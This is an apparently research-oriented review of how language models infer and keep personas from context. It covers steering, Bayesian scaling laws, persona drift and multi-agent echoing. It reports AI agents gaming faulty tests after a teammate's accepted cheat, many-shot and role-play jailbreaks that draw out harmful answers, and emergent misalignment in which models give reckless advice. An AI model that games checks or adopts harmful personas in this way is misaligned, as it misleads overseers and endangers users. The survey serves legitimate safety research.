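| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 27% | 14% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 73% | 90% |
| 64 | 95% | 99.96% |

Bigelow and colleagues combined the examples with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a network (its activations) while it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations over prompts that ended in the character's answer, did the same for prompts that ended in the opposite answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction inside the network that corresponds to the character. They then added some multiple m of it at one layer. In their formula, this adds a fixed amount to the log odds:

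log odds = a·m + b + γ N^(1−α)

The amount a·m does not depend on the examples, so steering acts like a change of prior. In the invented case, steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the switch from 25 examples to 9, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 49.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to results at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also worked for a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the characters after only a few examples. For traits that chat models readily show anyway, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

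These results strongly support the claim that steering and examples add up on the log scale, at least for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50%, even after many examples. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of examples alone, because the fit had already used prompts of every length. The formula also isn't specific to personas. It predicted the results almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, when the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news.

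### Why later examples add less

If a character's answers are independent, each one should multiply an ideal Bayesian's odds by about the same factor, just as each Yes multiplied the odds of author A by four in the two-author example, so the log odds should grow in proportion to the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues started from this rule but modified it because earlier experiments had found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α. Summing A/n^α over N examples gives about A N^(1−α) / (1−α), which is their evidence term with γ = A/(1−α). The exponent therefore describes how models behave and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

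Slower growth can still be good inference, perhaps because the examples overlap. A questionnaire on psychopathy may ask about callousness in many wordings, and someone who has agreed with ten such statements will probably agree with an eleventh. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to a model's predictions of random walks through a grid or ring of words. They interpret α as the diminishing return from correlated observations, although they also conclude that copying works alongside inference.

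Another possible reason is that "everything else" includes many characters, some of them very similar to the psychopath. Suppose the psychopath always gives a certain kind of answer, while other people give it at rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The probability that a randomly chosen other person gives N such answers in a row is 1/(N + 1), so N examples raise the log-odds of the psychopath by only ln(N + 1). A hundred examples then add 4.6, compared with 69 if the only alternative were a person who gave that answer half the time. Later examples add less because the early ones rule out the people least like the psychopath, and those who remain are harder to tell apart from him.

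In that case, though, the model should start giving the psychopath's answers long before it assigns that character a probability near 1, because the other people who still fit the examples would give the same answers. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the character's answer equals the probability the model assigns to the character. If the alternatives are this varied, the two probabilities can differ greatly.

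A model may also give less weight to older text. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) showed small models 100 rolls of a loaded die that began to favour a different face halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian filter that raises its previous posterior to a power before updating on each new roll. A power of 1 means perfect memory, and lower powers mean faster forgetting. The best-fitting power was below 1 for every model, and lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. However, every sequence in the study contained a change, so a good predictor that allowed for changes would also have discounted the old rolls.

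If examples were forgotten at a steady rate, their combined weight would level off, whereas in the belief-dynamics model it grows without limit, as N^(1−α). For instance, if every example lost 10% of its weight each time another arrived, a thousand examples could never be worth more than ten fresh ones. The persona experiments do not clearly distinguish a ceiling from slow growth, because they stopped at 128 examples, when the answers were already close to 100% in either case. They do count against the kind of entrenchment in which models favor a new character more strongly simply because the text has already followed it for a while. If that happened, later examples should add more than earlier ones.

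### Whether post-training changes the prior or the evidence

Chat models begin with low odds for psychopaths partly because post-training discourages such answers. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked what exactly it changes. They started from the same average over possible sources as the persona argument. With two sources, the probability that the next example is of the kind already shown n times is

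P = [ρ₁ p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁ p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ p₂^(Kn)]

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the sources, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of producing such an example. K measures how much the model learns from each example. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation for the two authors who answer yes-or-no questions.

Post-training could suppress a behaviour by lowering its prior (ρ), by slowing learning from examples (K), or by damaging the model's knowledge of the behaviour (p). Arora and colleagues first looked for these changes in small transformers trained on GINC, a set of synthetic documents from five known sources. When they trained these models further on just one source, modest amounts of training strongly raised that source's prior but left the models' knowledge of the other sources largely intact. Larger models needed more training to move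 the prior. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts affected the models' knowledge of all five sources, including the preferred one.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality questionnaires. The tuned model had a lower prior for the unwanted behaviour. But as the number of examples grew, the fitted posterior rose to its maximum in both versions, and the suppressed behaviour returned. They conclude that instruction tuning mostly changes how likely a behaviour is before any examples are given, without removing what the model has learned about it.

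This conclusion depends on the formula, and other formulas fit about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and between 0.160 and 0.168 for three curves with no Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Their curve did forecast better. When they fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the examples in the synthetic data, the Bayesian curve's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative.

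Their formula also assumes that every example carries the same weight, whereas the belief-dynamics model gives later ones less weight. This changes how much protection a lower prior gives. Suppose post-training makes the character in the invented case a thousand times less likely before the model sees any examples. If every example adds the same evidence, the switch moves from 25 examples to about 60. If the total evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples, the switch moves to about 142.

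In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a model's loss on responses it was trained to avoid falls as a power of the number of examples in the prompt. They also found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) raised the starting point of this curve without changing its slope, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). A lower prior would have roughly the same effect.

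Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and in others the assistant behaved properly at the end after giving harmful or insulting replies. The fine-tuning made the slope much flatter on four test sets, and in some cases removed it. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its users, the original model gave an acceptable reply only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so 97% to 100% of the time.

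The fine-tuned model still learned an unrelated task from examples as well as before, so the training had not made it a slower learner in general. A Bayesian explanation is that the training changed what bad replies are evidence of. If the training data often contain an ordinary reply after a series of bad ones, the series reveals little about who writes the next reply. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one fairly small model, with at most 48 examples, and the curve might steepen in longer prompts. Still, their result suggests that training can do more than change the prior, even though common post-training methods happen to change only that.

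### A persona carried by yes-or-no answers

In the experiments so far, the examples openly displayed the persona. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a persona could carry over into a new prompt through answers with no visible connection to that persona. Radmard first told a model to play either a sound adviser or one who gives dangerous advice on a single subject, such as sport or finance. After the model answered questions about safety in that role, Radmard asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no.

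Radmard selected the questions on which the two advisers' answers tended to differ most, paired each with the answer one of them was more likely to give, and put these pairs in a new prompt without the role or the advice. The baseline used the same questions with random answers. In most cases, the dangerous adviser's answers to the nonsense questions made dangerous advice more likely in the new prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, this happened in every safety category, and answers collected after advice on one subject also affected advice on others.

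The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the result to a "drive for self-consistency", meaning that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context. This is carry-over. Copying is unlikely, because a list of yeses and noes contains no advice to copy. People who give dangerous advice presumably have no special opinion about teaspoons either, so the connection between the answers and the advice probably comes from the model's own habits. A coherent predictor would still have to take this connection into account. If the model says yes more often in one persona than in another, Bayes' rule makes a yes evidence for that persona, even when the question is trivial.

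The effect may be small in practice. Radmard chose the most revealing questions and measured changes in the probabilities of prepared answers rather than the advice the model would actually write. A few ordinary yes-or-no answers in a conversation would normally carry much less information.

One variation reversed the result for Mistral. Radmard removed the instructions to play the dangerous adviser before asking the nonsense questions, but left the dangerous advice in the context. The resulting answers made dangerous advice less likely in the new prompt. If the model had simply inferred a dangerous adviser from the advice, the answers should still have made such advice more likely. Radmard suggests that the model may have adopted a "defensive" persona when nothing in the prompt explained the bad advice. No experiment has tested this, but the reversal shows that a model does not always continue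 as the character its earlier replies suggest.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved less regularly. The answers hardly changed its financial advice, and only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every category. Removing the instructions strengthened the effect of the sports answers on sports advice instead of reversing it. A general theory of persona inference would have to explain why the two models react so differently to the same treatment.

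### Bad advice as an example and as a quotation

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow examples of bad behaviour make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning, and later experiments produced it through the prompt alone. Fine-tuning may work differently from prompting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts resembling their training data, a pattern that was absent when a prompt set the persona.

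In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of the bad examples matters. They gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as a series of questions and answers that ended with a space for the next answer, or as excerpts from documents. They then asked 64 questions, many on other subjects, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of advice.

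The series of answers led to misaligned responses 30 percentage points more often than the documents did for financial advice, and 32 points more often for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, where the financial series produced misaligned responses 29% of the time and the documents 1%. For example, when someone asked about isolation after moving abroad, the model given the series recommended cutting off the person's social support, while the model given the documents recommended learning the language gradually and building a community.

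One would expect this pattern if a model keeps track of who is speaking, as in the test where a customs officer reads out a pirate's letters. Reckless advice in someone else's document is poor evidence about who will answer the next question. Simple copying would not produce this difference, because the advice was identical.

Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with persona inference. They placed the bad advice in actual earlier turns of the conversation, as the assistant's own replies, which should be better evidence of its persona than a list of examples. On its own, this produced misaligned responses at most 5% of the time. The rate for Gemini rose by about 45 percentage points only when the user also asked it to continue in the same manner. Perhaps Gemini treated the list of examples as an implicit request to complete a pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge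 that ordinary instruction following could explain why a request to continue bad advice leads to more of it.

Adding examples didn't always increase the effect, either. With financial advice, the gap between the two presentations was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as Gemini refused more often. The belief-dynamics formula can't produce such a decline. A longer series of reckless answers may also be stronger evidence that someone is trying to manipulate the model. The formula leaves out this possibility because it includes only one character and its opposite.

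The results also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 followed a request to continue when the bad advice appeared as the assistant's earlier replies, but hardly ever when it appeared as the output of a software tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents. Broad misbehaviour after a few bad examples therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and predicting human text does not make it inevitable in a chat model.

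### A teammate's accepted cheat

When AI agents work in teams, they see examples of other agents' behaviour as well as their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one of the visible tests because the test was faulty. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

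A single accepted cheat in the record also made other models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and that of gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid showed agents the same cheating code either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it came from a teammate, but only 72 of 84 did so when it appeared to be their own. If the agents had inferred a dishonest persona and continued it, their own cheating should have influenced them more than a teammate's.

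Approval had a clearer effect. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such statement. The statement describes how the system works and gives no example of anyone's behaviour, so it offers little basis for inferring a dishonest persona.

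Vaid's main explanation is that the agents treated acceptance as permission, much as people break a rule more readily when they have seen others do so with approval. This explanation often appeared in the agents' written reasoning. Vaid also found some evidence inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a signal that was 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when it had explicit permission to cheat. The signal averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label, although the margins of error overlap. A teammate's code also shows how to pass the faulty test, which may be why 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw.

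A model might use the same mechanism to learn a norm and to infer a persona, since both involve inferring something the text does not state. But the two should generalise differently. An agent that had taken on a dishonest persona might also invent a source or lie to a user, while one that had only learned that its team tolerates code written for the tests would have no reason to do either. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, so the experiments could not check for this difference. For now, the effects of approval and the weaker effect of the agent's own cheat favour a learned norm.

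### Replacing a persona and restoring it

If a model infers its persona from the text, the same inference can sustain that persona or replace it. Each ordinary reply from a chat model is further evidence that the speaker is the Assistant, but enough replies in the style of another character outweigh both that evidence and the prior from post-training. A model that learns more readily from its context will therefore keep its persona more steadily when the conversation supports it, and change it sooner when the conversation does not.

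Once the examples have changed the persona, carry-over supports the new one. In the invented case with square-root growth, the original persona has a probability of about 5% after 64 examples. If an ideal predictor that assigns this probability writes the rest of the text itself at temperature 1, the original persona will return to a probability of 90% in at most about 5% of runs, by the limit used earlier for hidden villains. Restoring it reliably requires new text from somebody else or removing the examples.

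New text from outside can sharply reduce misbehavior. When Liu and colleagues added a system message marking the bad advice as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned responses fell from 40–56% to zero in all four tests. Vaid found that when the record had no labels, an honest teammate's chat message warning about the faulty test reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

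Vaid also tested what happened when agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The experiment does not separate the effect of the earlier approval from that of the agents' own cheats, since both were still in the context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so most of the examples' influence disappeared without the original conversation.

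## How long a persona lasts in conversation

In an ordinary conversation, evidence about the persona arrives one message at a time instead of in a prompt full of examples, and the model writes about half of the messages. The pirate from the earlier example is probably committed to his accent but may be half-hearted. If the user's messages fit both possibilities equally well, and an ideal predictor writes the replies at temperature 1, then 93% of first replies will be in pirate talk, and so will 93% of hundredth replies. Each conversation settles on one kind of pirate, but the martingale property requires the average over many conversations to stay the same.

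Carry-over therefore doesn't predict that a persona will fade just because a conversation is long. If the conversation starts well, the persona should even become steadier, since twenty pirate replies in a row multiply the odds of the committed pirate by about 700,000. Recovery also predicts a flat average, though some replies may leave the persona before later ones return to it.

A persona's decline can still be good inference if the user's messages are evidence for a different character, or if speakers in the training text sometimes drop an act. Suppose a pirate has a 2% chance of dropping the accent before each reply, and a 0.5% chance of resuming it once dropped. The share of conversations with the accent is then 68% after 20 replies, 43% after 50 and 26% after 100, and it levels off at 20%. An ideal predictor trained on such speakers would reproduce this decline. To judge whether a model's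 persona fades too fast, a researcher would need to know how long people keep up a role, but studies of drift usually compare a model with its own first replies or its default behaviour.

### Assigned roles fade towards the default

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that a persona could fade within eight rounds, where a round is one message from each side. The researchers gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as to be joyful or to reply in French, and let them talk. They then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, the copy that played the assistant gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it could know only from that copy's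 messages.

Since a second model wrote the user's side, this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the partner's influence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the user's messages in advance. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Gaston, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, "What is your favorite book or author?" In others, the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the same sets of test questions at each point. A judge model also rated the characters' replies in the dialogues for knowledge, style and consistency.

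All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when the user asked for practical help. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the character description was always available. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

As the characters faded, the models moved towards their ordinary behaviour rather than becoming erratic, both in the questionnaire answers described earlier and on other measures. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. Refusals of harmful requests also rose towards the ordinary level. When asked how to kill someone in the most painful way, Gemma 3 27B at first answered in the voice of the vampire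 Lestat, but after 102 rounds it refused.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found the same direction of drift in personas defined only by tone. Over 100 turns, sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and cold personas became warmer in all three models tested. Both kinds of persona moved towards each model's default manner, which random instability would not produce.

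The interview results are harder to explain by carry-over. Every question invited the model to speak as the character, and every answer in character added evidence for that character, yet the characters still faded. Temperature may have contributed, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. A vampire can begin an answer in many ways, while the Assistant has a few stock openings. If the vampire's 70% of the probability is split evenly over ten openings and the Assistant's 30% over two, each vampire opening has a 7% chance and each Assistant opening has 15%. The model would then always open as the Assistant, and that opening would become evidence for the Assistant. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Kenneth Li and colleagues found drift at temperature 1.

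### The default Assistant can drift as well

A chat model that is assigned a role drifts towards the Assistant persona, while one that starts as the Assistant can only drift away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues developed a measure that distinguishes these two directions of drift.

They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had them answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages:

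axis = average for the Assistant − average for all the roles

A reply's position along this direction indicates how close the network's state is to its usual state as the Assistant. In Qwen, the pirate was one of the five roles least similar to the Assistant.

The researchers then had other models act as users in 100 conversations for each subject, each up to 15 turns long. As described earlier, the models drifted in therapy and philosophy but hardly in coding or writing. This pattern appeared in all three models with each of three simulated users. Messages that moved the model away from the Assistant included emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and requests for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept it near the Assistant.

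The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. But messages within a therapy conversation resemble one another, so the latest message would predict the position well even if the model were responding to the whole conversation. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by ending a long therapy conversation with a coding question and checking whether the reply returned immediately to the Assistant's usual range.

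The axis comes partly from pre-training. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the Assistant end, continuations of "My job is to" more often described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less often a spiritual purpose. This fits the view that the Assistant draws on helpful characters already in the training text.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift, by a method called activation capping. If h is the network's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, and τ is a chosen minimum, the method changes the activations as follows:

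h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. With a minimum of 5, capping raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. On prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers, capping several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. So the position on the axis affects behaviour, at least for these prompts.

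### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

Coding agents' contexts are far longer than these conversations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took a recorded session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps and copied its context at 12 points. They added a question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so that the questions didn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the manner of a standard assistant. A model might answer that it has no preferences after the filler, but that it prefers Python after the real session.

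On five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Ding and colleagues then extended the test to 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The gap had appeared by the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly.

The sessions also included 169 compactions, in which the software replaces older text with a summary to free up space. On average, a compaction changed the gap by only −0.03 points. If drift came from a gradual build-up of old text, removing that text should have reduced it. An ideal predictor could behave the same way, because it can identify the kind of text from a few pages, and a summary preserves that information. Sessions from unrelated projects and sessions with shuffled contents had similar effects, which also suggests that the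 kind of text matters more than its specific history.

The drift in these results is mild. A model that names a favourite language is still acting as an assistant, and the models scored close to the maximum on questions about their identity with or without the real session. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their pooled estimate was only about 1% of the scale. All 23 models in the comparison read a session that Claude had written, so it did not test how models respond to long histories of their own. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so newer models do not all drift less.

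### When two models talk to each other

A human user often brings a conversation back to its subject, but when two models talk, each one's output becomes part of the other's input, and small tendencies can grow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words.

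*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested whether other models have such end states. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to each side. The researchers converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' debates started in the same region but ended in separate ones. In squared distance, the gap between a model's endings and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4 times the spread of its own endings. The pattern also appeared without assigned sides, so the roles alone did not cause it.

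When two different models debated, most moved towards the region where their partner would have ended up with a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measure this pull on a scale from 0, if a model ends up where it would have with its own copy, to 1, if it moves all the way to its partner's region. The pull averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

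These averages probably overstate the pull. If a model's last reply to its own copy happens to fall unusually far from the partner's region, its reply in another debate will tend to fall closer even if the partner has no influence. A more direct measure supports a real but smaller effect. On average, the two models in a pair ended 24% closer together than they would have if each had debated its own copy. The assigned opinions followed no single pattern. GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

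A model can also take over its partner's role, for example when a model playing a buyer begins to speak as the seller. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found this in up to 70% of them, depending on the model and task. It appeared in longer conversations, after seven or more turns per agent. Models that reason before answering still did it in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning did not reduce the rate.

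Models seem to lose their personas partly because they confuse who said what. *SPASM* reports an experiment that changed only how the conversation history identified speakers. With the usual labels and GPT-4o-mini on both sides, human annotators found echoing in 82% of sampled conversations. When the history instead marked each message as coming from the model itself or from its partner, they found none. The new labels also reduced persona drift, though they did not eliminate it, and they added no information about the personas. Apparently, these models could continue a character but sometimes inferred the wrong speaker and so continued the wrong one.

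### What reminders restore

If a role fades because its description has lost influence, repeating the description should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who were telling a friend about their day at school. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, judge models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

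Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the software inserted a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona or the student's full description, either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting level. In a further version, another model compared the current symptoms with the original ones and wrote instructions about the behaviours that had changed.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
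|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions on specific behaviours, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening brought no clear overall advantage. The specific instructions worked best, but the model that wrote them had access to scores on the same 18 symptoms used to measure the result, so they partly steered the simulated student toward what was being measured. Some of the fall in scores may not be drift, because a real student might also mention fewer symptoms after describing a difficult lesson, and the study had no human conversations for comparison.

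Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, but the reply itself remained. A reply that strongly displays the persona should be evidence for it in the next few replies, so the experiment indirectly tests whether the persona carries over. When the reminder was the full description, given on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. The restored behaviour evidently did little to sustain the persona, although the 5.2-point fall includes the steep early decline before the first reminder.

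Drift sometimes levels off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this when it measured how far models departed from their goals in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the departure. Leins and colleagues suggest that in task-oriented conversations, the partner's requests may keep reminding the model of its goal, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the assigned persona.

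A software fault made it possible to test the effect of removing a persona's description instead of repeating it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and one day began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied Paul's description only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the earlier conversation was still in the context, but the system prompt contained only the agent software's general instructions.

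When Fraile Navarro supplied the description on every turn, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions, even after 15 automated status checks. When later turns lacked the description, it failed in 37 of 40, usually by denying that it was Paul or that the user was talking to it. A single status check was enough to cause this. But when a conversation rich in details about Paul came first instead of status checks, the agent made no such denial in any of 20 sessions without the description. Carry-over predicts this difference, because a long personal conversation contains much more evidence of Paul than a status check does. An agent that makes no denial may still have lost the persona, though. In another test, all ten agents that seemed to be conversing normally called themselves Claude when asked who was speaking.

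Agents that resumed normal conversation after a failure usually did not resume the persona. When the user pointed out that the agent was reading his messages, normal conversation resumed in 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger set of sessions that had recovered this way, only 1 of 18 agents answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with 17 of 17 that still had the description. Restoring the description prevented the failure in every session in two sets of ten, and it returned the agent to speaking as Paul in all five conversations where the agent had just spoken of Paul as somebody else. The experiments used only one model. The remaining system prompt also still assigned the agent a different job, so the return to Claude may reflect the agent following that prompt as well as a tendency to revert to the default Assistant.

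### Explanations of drift

One explanation is that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that the share of LLaMA2-7B's attention going to the system prompt dropped from one reply to the next but stayed nearly constant within each reply. To counteract the drop, they replaced the share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This kept the larger LLaMA2 model closer to its instructions. For the same loss of general knowledge, it worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt. But extra attention to an instruction would probably strengthen its effect whatever had caused the drift, so this result doesn't establish that declining attention was the cause.

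Fading attention also doesn't explain several results. The models that drifted from the Assistant in therapy conversations had no system prompt to attend to. Practical requests weakened fictional characters more than interviews did, even after controlling for the number of tokens. In coding sessions, drift appeared early and then stopped growing.

The user's messages explain more of these differences, in a way that fits author inference. People ask assistants for recipes and checklists, so such requests are evidence that an assistant will answer. They should keep a chat model near its default and draw a model away from Gaston, and the experiments found both effects. Emotional disclosures and questions about consciousness usually go to confidants or mystics, and they moved models away from the Assistant. The same inference can produce drift toward the Assistant or away from it. Author inference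 doesn't explain why characters faded in interviews, where every question was addressed to them.

For a model to drift back to the default Assistant later in a conversation, some pull toward the Assistant seems necessary, but a strong prior is not enough. A prior enters the Bayesian calculation only once. The system prompt outweighs it at the start, and each reply in character should then add evidence for the role. A fixed prior could pull the model back later only if the model gave less weight to older evidence, as small models did when predicting rolls of a loaded die.

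Suppose, for illustration, that the log odds of the role are −5 before any evidence, that the system prompt adds 8, and that all evidence loses 10% of its weight every round. If each round supplies new evidence e, the total approaches 10e, and the log odds approach

−5 + 10e

If an interview supplies evidence worth 0.8 per round, the log odds stay at 3 and the probability of the role stays at 95%. If practical requests supply only 0.3 per round, the probability falls to 44% after ten rounds and 20% after twenty, then levels off at 12%. A strong default, forgetting and evidence from the user together reproduce the faster loss in practical dialogues, the return to the default, and the plateau. They reproduce the decline in interviews only if interviews supply somewhat less than 0.8 per round.

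This forgetting is good inference if speakers in the training text change character often enough to justify the 10% discount. If they don't, it departs from author inference, and fading attention is one possible cause.

Post-training could also pull a model back to its default voice without any inference about who is speaking. If training rewards clear and useful answers, a plain recipe may score better than one in Gaston's voice. In the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models followed general instructions less well when playing a character, and in the interview dialogues this gap narrowed as the character faded.

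## Whether a predictor has a reason to make its own text consistent

In every explanation of drift so far, earlier messages or habits from training shape the next reply. A model with a consistency goal would choose its reply partly to make later text easier to predict. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University, has used active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to argue that changes in training could push language models in roughly this direction.

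### Changing the model or changing the world

Active inference describes a living thing as a system that constantly predicts what its senses will detect. When a prediction is wrong, the system can correct its model of the world or act to make the world fit the prediction. For example, an animal's model might firmly predict a normal body temperature. If the animal overheats, it can remove the error by moving into the shade. A prediction that the animal acts on instead of revising works like a desire, and researchers call it a fixed prior. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes these agents as representing both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions.

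The theory's measure of error is called variational free energy:

free energy = −log p(observation) + KL(belief ‖ posterior)

Here p is the system's model, and "belief" is its current estimate of what caused the observation. Perception reduces the second term by bringing that estimate closer to the Bayesian posterior. Learning changes p so that similar observations become less surprising. Action changes the observation itself. The first term has the same form as a language model's training loss, which makes the comparison tempting. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit calls the field very ambitious because its supporters claim to have a general theory of agency in living systems. His argument about language models depends only on the narrower point that a system can reduce error either by changing its beliefs or model, or by changing what it observes.

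*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) treats pretraining as a language model's perception and each token it generates as a tiny action. The tokens affect the world because people publish the model's text, carry out its plans, feed its output to other software and pick up its ideas. Some of the consequences end up on the internet, where developers collect text to train later models.

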